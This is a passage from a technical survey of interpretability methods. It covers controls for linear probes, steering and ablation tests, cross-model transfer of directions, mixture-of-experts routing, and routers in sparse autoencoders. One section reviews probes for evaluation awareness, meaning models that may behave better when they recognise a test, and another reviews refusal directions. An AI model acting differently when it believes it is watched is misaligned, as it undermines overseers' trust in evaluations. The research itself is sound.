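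Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can overstate the model's contribution, because with a fixed number of examples, a baseline with more features finds the separating direction less accurately. Braun simulated data without contamination and tested the largest difference across layers at a nominal error rate of 5%. The test wrongly reported contamination in 3% of runs when the baseline had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200. The baseline's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, which widened the gap with the probe.

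Braun's alternative compares layers with one another. If $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, $B$ is the baseline, and the weights $w_\ell$ sum to zero, the baseline drops out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell (A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell.$$

Surface differences are also easier to detect at some layers than at others, by up to 29 points on WikiMIA. Braun corrects for this by splitting the unseen texts into two groups that differ on the surface, as a placebo.

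The correction itself adds noise. Braun applied the method to models whose training data deliberately included a random part of a test file, repeated 7 or 50 times. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, oddly for the model with fewer repetitions. When Braun repeated the placebo split with other random seeds, the correction varied more than the shuffled-label null did. Accounting for this extra variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. It is therefore safer to use a text baseline to decide whether a dataset is suitable than to subtract the baseline from the results.

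Another approach is to collect prompts whose surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word counts, short word sequences or sentence embeddings. This is good evidence that the probes use more than those cues, although a stronger text classifier might close the gap.

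### The wording around the prompt

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, so researchers have looked for signs of this recognition in activations. They take the mean activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtract the mean on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is a direction, and the model's score is how well that direction separates a new set of test-like and ordinary prompts at the best layer:

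$$\max_\ell \left|\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5\right|.$$

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) paired six descriptions of an evaluation with six of ordinary use and put all 36 pairings around identical task texts, so only the descriptions differed. It scored four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pairing. With the same evaluation prompt, which described a monitored trial, the correlation was +0.94 when the ordinary-use prompt described an agent partway through a job and −0.82 when it described a private everyday chat. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) had reported correlations of opposite sign, and both values lie within Noël's range.

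A correlation over four models is unreliable, but the slopes were not just noise. When Noël split the test prompts in half, the 36 slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other. The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions built from different wordings averaged 0.37.

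Researchers can therefore make a comparison between models reliable by adding wordings, but not by adding test prompts. Noël estimates that about nine wordings are needed, even if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. The exact number is based on four models and on wordings chosen by one researcher. The two other model families that Noël tested also gave both positive and negative correlations, though most wordings gave a positive one.

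The test prompts had a separate flaw. The test-like ones were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones were real user requests, so a classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Classes that differ this much also differ a little along most directions. For a random direction, the expected squared separation is roughly

$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

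where $\delta$ is the gap between the class means and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance within the classes. Picking the best of 24 to 36 layers raises the score further.

A direction's score should therefore be compared with that of a direction without content, scored in the same way. To build such directions, Noël took the 204 pairs of prompts that Manek had used and flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. One of four models scored clearly above this null with one prompt format, and two others did with another format, but none did with both. Noël draws no conclusion about whether models represent being tested. Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that the score rises with model size still held after the one correction Noël could apply, which lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.56.

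Random controls are easy to misread. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses activations to 64 random combinations of their entries before probing, and warns that this is not a chance baseline because much of the original information survives. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scores several random directions and uses the highest score as a conservative baseline. This comparison tests whether a random direction would have done as well, but not whether a different prompt wording would have changed the result.

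### From readable to used

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. To test this in Llama, Jalal-Kamali took the mean activation before clarifying questions, subtracted the mean before answers, and added the resulting direction to the activations while the model wrote. On 50 held-out requests, adding the direction at the highest strength raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it at the highest strength lowered the share to 0%. At that strength, the added or subtracted vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, so the results show that the direction can affect whether the model asks a question, but not that it normally does.

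Removing the direction is closer to a test of normal use. For a direction $\hat{w}$ of length 1, the operation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the size of the drop after such an ablation does not prove whether the model needs the information, though researchers often read it that way. Jiang trained small networks on three artificial tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), composing permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction from a layer, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal in a transformer on the bracket task, and went from 0.987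 to 0.988 in Mamba, another type of network, on parity.

Suppose, for example, that a layer stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can recover $y$ perfectly. If later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though the layer still contains $y$. The model's output doesn't change if later layers use only the second copy, even though the output depends on $y$.

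Jiang therefore repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached, then removes all the collected directions together while the model runs. On parity and permutations, removing a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. The earlier near-zero drops were therefore a badly misleading measure of what these models depend on.

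The method covers only information that a linear probe can find, and removal was usually incomplete in pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions from a 128-dimensional layer was destructive in itself, so only smaller deletions are informative there. Still, the test can show that a network doesn't need the information a probe detects. In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a newly trained parity probe to chance, but the network solved the task as well as before.

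Jalal-Kamali's ablation is still useful because it caused a drop in clarifying questions that ablating random directions did not, which shows that Llama's behaviour is sensitive to this direction. It does not show that the direction holds all the relevant information, and the clarifying questions that remained are a reason to doubt that it does.

### Directions that carry over to other models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether directions found in one model work in another. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then sent a direction through the map and compared its effect $E$ with that of the second model's own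 direction:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result without any direction. One direction makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. Another ranks candidate answers by correctness, which Armstrong and colleagues tested on two sets of questions, ARC and TruthfulQA. The average recovery $R$, in per cent, depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

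| Direction and map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real direction, map from ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 |
| Real direction, map from ordinary questions and task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 |
| Real direction, map from school mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 |
| Random direction, map from ordinary questions | 0 | −149 | −3 |

Negative values mean the direction ranked answers worse than the model did without it. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery to 102%.

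Such transfer is hard to explain as a pure tool artifact. If the refusal direction came from noise in one model's activations, there would be no reason to expect a map fitted without labels to turn it into a direction that makes another model refuse. Random directions sent through the same kind of map had no such effect. Armstrong and colleagues also built a refusal direction from scratch in the second model with the same 32 prompts, and it worked about as well as the transferred one. They conclude that the mechanism itself corresponds across models.

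The argument is weaker for probes that only read information out. All these models represent the format and topic of a prompt, so a probe that relies on format could transfer to another model just as well as one that detects something deeper. In Jalal-Kamali's control, a probe's success on a second model counted against it, because it showed how much of that success came from the prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) checks for this by training the same kind of classifier on the prompt text alone and comparing it with the probes on 2,474 prompts from other collections.

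Transfer also leaves open whether a property is particular to one model. A successful transfer shows that the models share something, but the first model may have more of it or use it differently. A transfer can also fail only because the map was poor. Maps fitted on one subject predicted activations on other subjects less accurately than guessing the average. Armstrong and colleagues therefore compute a coverage score from 0 to 1, which measures how much of a direction lies where the map's training prompts vary. Refusal directions with scores above 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. If a direction failed to transfer despite high coverage, that would be better evidence of a difference between the models.

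## Knowing what router training produces by itself: lessons from mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router is part of the model under study and is trained with the rest of it. Some interpretability tools, such as Switch SAE, RouteSAE and NR-SAE, also contain routers, trained by much the same rules. Experiments on mixture-of-experts models matter for these tools because they show which patterns the rules create regardless of what the data contain.

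### From scores to a choice of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ experts in place of a single MLP block. Its router holds one vector $e_i$ for each expert, the expert embedding, and multiplies it with the token's activation $h$ to get a score, which softmax turns into a probability:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j)}.$$

Only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities process the token. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of those experts and $F_i$ is the function that expert $i$ computes, the layer's output is the weighted sum

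$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} p_i \, F_i(h).$$

With four experts and $k = 2$, scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The output is $0.61\,F_1(h) + 0.22\,F_2(h)$, and experts 3 and 4 are not run. Many models rescale the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1.

This saves computation, but it limits what the router can learn. Expert 3 might have handled the token better than expert 1, but the loss depends only on the experts that ran. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, compared the routes that four trained models chose with other routes that use the same amount of computation. The chosen routes were good on tokens that the model predicted confidently, but on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the router's choice was uninformative and the same model had better routes. Retraining only the last layer's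 router changed how often two of the models solved competition mathematics problems.

### How a small lead becomes a collapse

Suppose a layer has two equally capable experts, A and B, and sends each token to the one with the higher router score. The router's parameters are random, so A's score minus B's varies from token to token, evenly between −1 and +1. By chance, the router also adds 0.1 to this difference on every token, so A receives 55% of the tokens.

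Because A trains on more text, it improves faster, and the router learns to score it higher. If A's lead in share grows by half each round, its share goes from 55% to 58, 61, 67, 75, 88 and finally 100%. B then gets no text to learn from and can't catch up, which is called routing collapse. These numbers are invented, but this feedback happens in real training. A won only because of its random start. If B had started with a lead of 0.1, it would have won instead.

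The size of the initial lead depends on how much the activations differ between tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (*Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, ICML 2026 workshop) studied routers at random initialisation. If the activations differ a lot, a random router spreads the tokens across experts. If the activations are nearly alike, the same few experts get the highest scores for almost every token, so a router can be unbalanced before training.

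### Balance that training imposes

The standard remedy is an extra training term, the load-balancing loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the expert's average probability over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Leaving out $\alpha$, the loss is 1 when all experts have equal shares and equal probabilities, and close to $N$ when one expert gets all the tokens and nearly all the probability. The shares $f_i$ change in jumps, so training cannot adjust them directly and instead lowers the probabilities, most strongly for the busiest experts. In the example above, this would return the split to about half and half.

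Equal use of the experts is therefore not evidence that the text falls into $N$ equally common kinds. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the text is 70% English prose and 10% each of code, mathematics and Spanish. Perfect balance gives every expert 25% of the tokens. One expert can specialise in prose, but the remaining 45 percentage points of prose have to go to the other three, so each would process 15 points of prose and only 10 of its own speciality.

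Nor does balance always make a better model. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, trained a small language model with and without the balancing term. Without it, routing collapsed in the early and late layers, yet perplexity was 10.674, against 10.667 with it. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

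Most recent open models balance their experts in another way, with a bias that the layer adds to each expert's score when it picks the top $k$. After every training step, the bias goes down a little for each expert that received more than an equal share of the tokens and up a little for each that received less. The token counts then reveal little about the router, because the bias evens them out whatever the router's scores are. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) therefore measures the gap between the largest and smallest bias in a layer. If the router scores one expert 0.1 higher than another on every token, their biases have to differ by about 0.1 to even out the two experts' loads.

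Hernanz used this measure to compare two optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes. Runs with the same random seed started from the same parameters and trained on the same text. In the first mixture-of-experts layer of a small model, the gap averaged 0.084 with the older optimiser, AdamW, and 0.194 with Muon, which most leading open models of this kind now use. Early in training, the busiest expert in that layer received 1.1 times an equal share under AdamW and about four times under Muon.

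Under Muon, the activations entering this router shared a large component, which favoured the same experts on every token. Subtracting the average activation removed the overload on those experts and changed the loss by less than 0.003. This router's strong preference for a few experts came from the optimiser and was of almost no use to the model.

Wang and colleagues had found that Muon keeps expert usage more even than AdamW does. Their comparison used one seed, no balancing method and the same learning rate for both optimisers, whereas Hernanz tuned each rate separately. When Hernanz halved Muon's rate to match AdamW's, about three quarters of the difference disappeared, so the learning rate may explain much of the disagreement.

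### Gradients that pull activations towards experts

Routers also change the activations they sort. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, worked out how, for a layer that adds a single expert's weighted output to the activation. Changing $h$ affects the loss in two ways: it changes what the chosen expert $m$ computes, and it changes the weight $p_m$ on the expert's output. The second effect contributes this term to the gradient:

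$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j e_j, \qquad c_j = p_m(\delta_{jm} - p_j)\,\big(F_m(h) \cdot g\big),$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output, and $\delta_{jm}$ is 1 if $j = m$ and 0 otherwise. If the expert's output helps, $F_m(h) \cdot g$ is negative. Training steps go against the gradient, so they move $h$ towards the embedding of the chosen expert and away from the others. Tokens that share an expert become more alike.

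This part of the gradient is a combination of the expert embeddings, so it can only move $h$ within the space they span. In Chi and colleagues' model, that space has at most 32 dimensions, while an activation has 768. They call the result representation collapse, which slightly overstates the effect because the other part of the gradient can move $h$ in any direction. To measure the effect, they grouped tokens by expert and calculated the ratio of the spread within groups to the spread between them. The ratio fell steadily during training but did not approach zero.

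Neat clusters of activations around experts are weak evidence that the groups are natural, since training the router may have helped create them. Training a tool on a frozen model cannot change the model's activations, but the tool's router and dictionaries can still adapt to each other.

Chi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model twelve times, changing only the random seed, and the runs divided the work among the experts differently. A modified design produced almost the same division every time. That design freezes the router and the experts during fine-tuning, which removes one source of variation, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the data determined the division.

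### Frozen, random and replaced routers

If learning to route matters, a model with a learned router should beat one whose router never learns. Fan and colleagues tested this on models about the size of GPT-2's smallest version, with four experts in each layer and two active at a time. One version learned its router as usual. Another kept the router frozen at its random starting values, and a third drew new random router parameters at every training step. They repeated the comparison with routers that choose experts once for a whole sequence of text. The perplexities were as follows:

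| Router | Wikipedia, per token | OpenWebText, per token | Wikipedia, per sequence | OpenWebText, per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.91 | 22.63 | 10.67 | 24.98 |
| Frozen | 9.81 | 22.69 | 10.60 | 24.59 |
| Redrawn at every step | 11.75 | 26.88 | 11.69 | 26.43 |

Learning to route brought no clear benefit. The frozen router was slightly better than the learned one in three of the four comparisons, though each figure comes from a single run. Redrawing the router gave much worse results, about as bad as those of an ordinary model with no experts and one MLP block per layer, which scored 11.82 and 26.20.

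A frozen router works because it consistently gives similar scores to similar activations, so each expert trains on a stable part of the data. Meanwhile, the embeddings and other layers can adapt so that tokens which benefit from the same expert reach it. When the router changes at every step, each expert gets a random mixture of the data.

In 2021, researchers took a trained image classifier with experts in every second layer and replaced one router at a time with a random one. Most replacements in the earlier layers did little harm, but the last two routers were essential to the model's accuracy. Replacing all the routers from the first layer upwards quickly ruined performance.

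These results are compatible. Fan and colleagues' models had adapted to a frozen router throughout training. The image classifier had adapted to its learned routers, so the random replacements sent parts of images to experts that had trained on different kinds of input. A model trained with a frozen router would probably also fail if someone replaced that router afterwards. Damage from a swap shows that the router and experts had adapted to each other, but not that learned routing is better than random routing that the experts had trained with.

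Learned routing does seem to help when there are many experts. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. A standard learned router reached a perplexity of 32.76, and the best of their own designs, which has far fewer routing parameters, reached 33.93. Routing with random expert vectors that never changed gave 35.03, and routing by a fixed formula gave 36.04. An ordinary model that did the same amount of computation per token scored 34.49, so both fixed routers did worse than no routing. The fixed routers had only one run each, but the gaps are several times larger than the usual variation between runs. Poor routing probably does less harm in Fan and colleagues' models, where half of the experts process every token.

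A router may not need parameters of its own to divide tokens well. *Self-Routing* (2026) uses entries of the activation directly as routing scores, and its models performed about as well as those with a learned router and much better than those with random routing. According to Hernanz, the first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4, a leading open model, choose experts by applying a fixed formula to the token's identity. If an expert in those layers always handles a certain word, the formula fully explains why.

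### What experts specialise in

Developers of open models often report that text from different domains activates different experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace this to the fact that the router is a linear map. Let $R$ be the matrix whose rows are the expert embeddings, and let $\Pi$ project onto the directions along which activations vary most. Their first proposition states that, for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

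$$\|R h_a - R h_b\| \le \|R\Pi\| \, \|\Pi(h_a - h_b)\| + \|R(I - \Pi)(h_a - h_b)\|.$$

The last term is small in practice, so tokens with similar activations get similar scores. Tokens with similar scores can still have different activations, because the router may ignore whatever distinguishes them. Measurements on five trained models are consistent with both claims. The paper's summary overstates the result by calling similar activations "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use. The proposition supports only sufficiency, and only approximately, because a small change in the scores can change which experts are in the top $k$.

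The bound holds for any matrix $R$, including a random one. If a model has very different activations for legal and medical text, an untrained router will tend to separate them too. Domain differences in expert use are therefore evidence about the activations, and showing what the trained router adds requires comparing it with a random router on the same activations. Training does have some effect, since Wang and colleagues found that trained routers give less decisive scores when a text's words are shuffled or reversed.

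Their second proposition assumes that every activation in a batch is the sum of a shared vector $\mu$ and a part that differs between tokens and averages to zero. If the router's scores are small and it learns only to balance its experts, then $e_i \cdot \mu$ ends up nearly the same for every expert $i$. The shared vector then adds nearly the same amount to every score, so it has almost no effect on which experts the router chooses.

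What tokens share depends on the batch. In a batch made up of one legal document, they share the legal topic, so the balancing loss trains the router to ignore it. Real routers also learn from the main loss, so the effect should only be partial. The router of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, suppressed the shared direction, but the routers of two models trained without the loss did not. The models also differ in their optimisers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

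At a finer level, the link between content and experts is weak. Wang and colleagues ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they listed the experts that handled 80% of the work. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. So which model wrote a solution affected the choice of experts about as much as which problem it solved. But all the texts were mathematics, so this does not rule out experts that specialize in mathematics as a whole.

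In gpt-oss-20b's later layers, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model was reading its prompt (prefilling). Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by how much each was used on one handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose far more once the text included the model's responses, so someone who examined only prompts would have wrongly concluded that these layers barely use most of their experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-20b opens every response in the same way, and that its late activations predict that opening whatever the prompt is about. Two findings support this explanation: the overlap shrank when they removed the standard formatting around the prompt, and a model that does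 not write out its reasoning first showed no comparable overlap.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that an expert may specialise in a collection of unrelated narrow topics rather than a single broad domain, so researchers have been looking for the wrong kind of speciality. The first proposition allows for this, since different activations can get similar scores. Lasy and colleagues add two reasons why training might favour it. Unrelated topics seldom occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. And if a batch holds few topics, load balancing makes each topic spread over many experts.

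To test whether experts specialize by domain, the researchers took the 20 sparse-autoencoder latents that best predict each expert's use. A language model described each latent, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one domain should have all its latents in one cluster. On average, an expert's latents fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, another open model. Placing 20 latents at random in 50 equal clusters would fill about 16.6 of them, so an expert's latents are more alike than a random set but far from sharing a single theme.

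This is good evidence against the strict version of domain specialisation, but weaker evidence against a looser one, because a broad field such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The figure for chance also assumes clusters of equal size, and it would be lower if they were unequal. Shuffling the latents among the experts would give a better estimate of chance. Wang and colleagues are right that routing seldom follows obvious human categories, but it can be partly explained. Explanations that list several features scored 0.49 at predicting when gpt-oss-20b uses an expert, against 0.30 for explanations based on individual tokens.

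None of these studies has a known right answer. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) set out to provide one in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, using 32 experts, four of which process each token. Their reference router reserves four experts for each language. When it sorted every token by language, it did worse than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight. When it sorted only the half of the tokens most typical of one language and left the rest to a learned router, it beat every learned method they tried. The result for sorting every token fits an earlier finding by Fan and colleagues that sending whole sequences to a fixed expert for their language was slightly worse than learned routing.

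With languages as the reference, specialisation becomes measurable. Falke and colleagues find each expert's most common language, calculate that language's share of the expert's language-specific tokens, and average over experts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_d \frac{f_i^d}{f_i},$$

where $f_i^d$ counts the tokens of language $d$ that go to expert $i$. Across 98 configurations, the choice of balancing method made little difference. What mattered was how much text the balancing covered at once. Within a single sequence, which is usually in one language, the experts could be evenly used or specialised, but not both. Balancing over up to 64 sequences largely removed the conflict.

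Experts can therefore specialise by domain when the domains are distinct and the balancing allows it. Many training programs balance over the text on a single device, which may be only one sequence. This could produce the scattered specialities that Lasy and colleagues describe. OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens should contain many topics, so this explanation applies to OLMoE only if its balancing covered much smaller portions of text.

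In models with 9.6 billion parameters and an ordinary mix of training text, Falke and colleagues again found a lower loss when balancing covered more sequences, although the experts were equally used in every run. The improvement was largest on specialised text such as mathematics, as better specialisation would predict. They could not measure purity in these models because ordinary text has no reference division to compare with.

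## Reading a router that is part of the tool

Some sparse autoencoders contain a router, which researchers train together with the dictionary. The model under study may have no equivalent. GPT-2 has no experts and sends every activation through the same parameters, but a tool with 32 dictionaries will still divide GPT-2's activations into 32 groups. Those groups may or may not match a division within GPT-2.

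### One small dictionary at a time

The Switch SAE (2024) uses a router to save computation. An ordinary sparse autoencoder compares every activation with every latent, which becomes expensive when the dictionary is large. The Switch SAE splits the dictionary into many small autoencoders, its experts, and opens only one of them for each activation. The router turns the activation $x$ into a probability $p_i$ for each expert and picks the expert $i^*$ with the highest. The reconstruction is

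$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}\, E_{i^*}(x - b) + b,$$

where $E_{i^*}$ is the chosen expert's output and $b$ is a learned vector that all experts share. The training loss adds a load-balancing term to the reconstruction error, so the router learns to use its experts about equally whatever the model's activations are like.

This design encourages duplicated latents. Suppose the router sends computer code to expert 3 and recipes to expert 17. Both kinds of text contain numbers, but the tool cannot use expert 17's latents when the router has picked expert 3, so each expert needs its own latent for numbers. A researcher might label one "numbers in code" and the other "quantities in recipes" and conclude that the model has two separate concepts. The model may instead have a single direction for numbers, which the tool represents with two latents because the router separates code from recipes.

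Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, looked for such duplicates in tools trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as redundant if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any other latent. Redundancy was high when the tool activated one expert at a time. Their Switch SAE, which had 32 experts with 768 latents each (24,576 in total), reconstructed activations no better than a TopK SAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder that keeps only the $K$ strongest latents, even though the TopK SAE had just 768 latents. One would expect this if all 32 experts had learned much the same dictionary.

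Xu and colleagues made two changes. They used at least two experts for each activation and made all the latents in those experts compete for the same $K$ places. One expert can then supply the latent for numbers while another supplies the latent for recipes, and a duplicate in both would waste a place. They also amplified the difference between each latent's encoder weights and the average for its expert by a learned factor. They reported that the new design had 99% less redundancy and 24% less reconstruction error than existing designs of this kind.

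The 99% figure covers only near-copies. Two number latents with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would count as distinct, although they might be two halves of one concept. In the new design, latents within an expert remained similar to each other, while those in different experts did not. Xu and colleagues read the similarity within experts as coherence, but it could also mean that duplication now occurs within experts instead of between them.

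Researchers tested whether experts specialise by running 1,500 past-tense verbs through the tools and counting how often each expert was active. With one active expert, the verbs spread evenly over the experts. With two or more, a few experts handled most of the verbs, although the pattern was weaker with sixteen. GPT-2 and the verbs were the same each time, so the number of active experts, a setting of the tool, determined whether a group of "verb experts" appeared.

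The verb experts may still reflect GPT-2 itself, which may well represent past-tense verbs in a distinctive way that a poor tool could miss. But a linear router gives similar scores to similar activations even when its parameters are random, so some concentration of these verbs in particular experts should appear without any learned specialisation. Testing a random router with the same number of active experts would show how much. The same test on a GPT-2 with random parameters would help measure how much of the concentration depends on what GPT-2 has learned.

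### A router that chooses layers

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reads a single layer, so it can miss concepts that are clearest in another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed RouteSAE in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. It has one dictionary for several layers and a router that picks the layer to read at each token. They tested it on Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model with 16 layers, using 16,384 latents and about 100 million tokens of web text. The router could choose among the middle layers, from layer 3 to about layer 11, counting from zero.

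The router adds up the activations $x_i$ from all these layers, multiplies the sum by a learned matrix $W$ to get one score per layer, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$v = \sum_i x_i, \qquad \alpha = W v, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\alpha).$$

It then takes the layer $i^*$ with the highest probability and multiplies that layer's activation by the probability. A TopK SAE reconstructs the result, and the loss is the squared error:

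$$x_{\text{route}} = p_{i^*}\, x_{i^*}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x_{\text{route}} - \hat{x}_{\text{route}}\|^2.$$

The multiplication lets the router learn. The choice of layer changes in jumps, but $p_{i^*}$ changes smoothly with the scores, so the training algorithm can adjust $W$.

Shi and colleagues added up each layer's routing weights over the course of training and found that the totals formed a rough U, with more weight on the shallowest and deepest available layers than on those in between. They relate this to a 2021 study of transformers, which found that latents for particular words are most active in shallow layers and latents for longer patterns in deep ones. On this reading, the routing weights reflect where different kinds of concept are strongest in Llama.

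Their examples fit this account. Those from layers 3 and 4 are latents for units of weight and for variants of the word "Olympics", while those from layers 10 and 11 are latents for the pattern "more X than Y" and for phrases such as "do my best". But these are four selected cases among thousands of latents. Counting how many word-level latents come from the deep layers, and how many latents for longer patterns come from the shallow ones, would give stronger evidence.

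Shi and colleagues also report that the weights depend on the size of the dictionary and on how many latents may be active, which are settings of the tool and don't change Llama. A larger dictionary might use other layers because it has room for more kinds of concept, but the weights would then depend on the dictionary as well as on Llama. The totals also include routing choices from early in training, when the router had learned little.

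### What RouteSAE's loss rewards

The published equations suggest another influence on the router. The argument below is based on those equations and is not a finding by Shi and colleagues.

Let $r$ be the relative error, meaning the squared error divided by the squared length of the vector that the autoencoder has to reconstruct. That vector is $p_{i^*} x_{i^*}$, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = r\, p_{i^*}^2\, \|x_{i^*}\|^2.$$

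At equal relative error, the loss is proportional to the square of the winning probability. The router can therefore lower the loss by being less sure of its choice, even if the dictionary gets no better. The winning probability cannot fall below $1/L$ when there are $L$ layers, because it is the highest of $L$ numbers that add up to 1. With eight layers, a fall from 0.9 to 1/8 cuts the loss by a factor of

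$$\left(\frac{0.9}{1/8}\right)^2 = 7.2^2 \approx 52.$$

If the range includes layer 11, it has nine layers and the factor is about 66. Either way, the gain is far larger than a better dictionary could offer. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, normalised error ranged from about 0.15 for the best autoencoder to about 0.35 for the worst, a factor of little more than two.

The assumption of equal relative error is reasonable. If we ignore the vector $b$, which RouteSAE also has, halving the input halves every latent's activation and the whole reconstruction, so $r$ does not change. With $b$, the autoencoder does best when inputs from different tokens have about the same scale, which is another reason to expect $p_{i^*}$ to settle near one value.

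The gradient shows how this affects the choice of layer. For the score of layer $j$, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_j} = 2\, r\, p_{i^*}^2\, \|x_{i^*}\|^2\, (\delta_{j i^*} - p_j),$$

where $\delta_{j i^*}$ is 1 for the chosen layer and 0 for the others. Training moves against the gradient, so each step lowers the score of the layer that won and raises all the others. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a helpful expert's score goes up when it wins, and this can lead to routing collapse. In RouteSAE a layer loses ground by winning, however well the autoencoder reconstructs it. A good reconstruction helps only indirectly, because a smaller $r$ means a weaker push downwards.

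The loss discourages the router from strongly favoring any layer, so weight spread over several layers is not evidence that the router selects the layer where each concept is strongest.

When the router's probabilities are nearly flat, tiny differences determine which layer it selects. If one of eight layers has a score of 0.01 and the other seven have 0, its probability is 12.6% and theirs are 12.5% each. The autoencoder still reads only that layer. A count of how often each layer is selected would record this as a clear choice, even though the probabilities are almost equal.

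The analysis does not predict that the layer weights would form a U. If the order of the eight layers were random, the two end layers would have the two highest weights in only 1 of 28 cases, so the shape is some evidence of a real difference between layers. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and their weights may rise and fall together, which would make smooth shapes such as a U more common. If some layers get higher weights early in training, the dictionary could also learn to fit those layers better, which would raise their weights further. Retraining the tool from other random starts would at least show whether the U recurs.

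The Switch SAE also multiplies by a probability, but it does not have this problem because $p_{i^*}$ scales only the reconstruction, and the target is still $x$. A smaller probability makes the reconstruction too short unless the expert produces larger values, so lower router confidence does not itself reduce the loss. RouteSAE shrinks the target as well. Its router could learn without this incentive if the autoencoder read the unscaled activation, multiplied its reconstruction by $p_{i^*}$ and compared the result with the unscaled activation.

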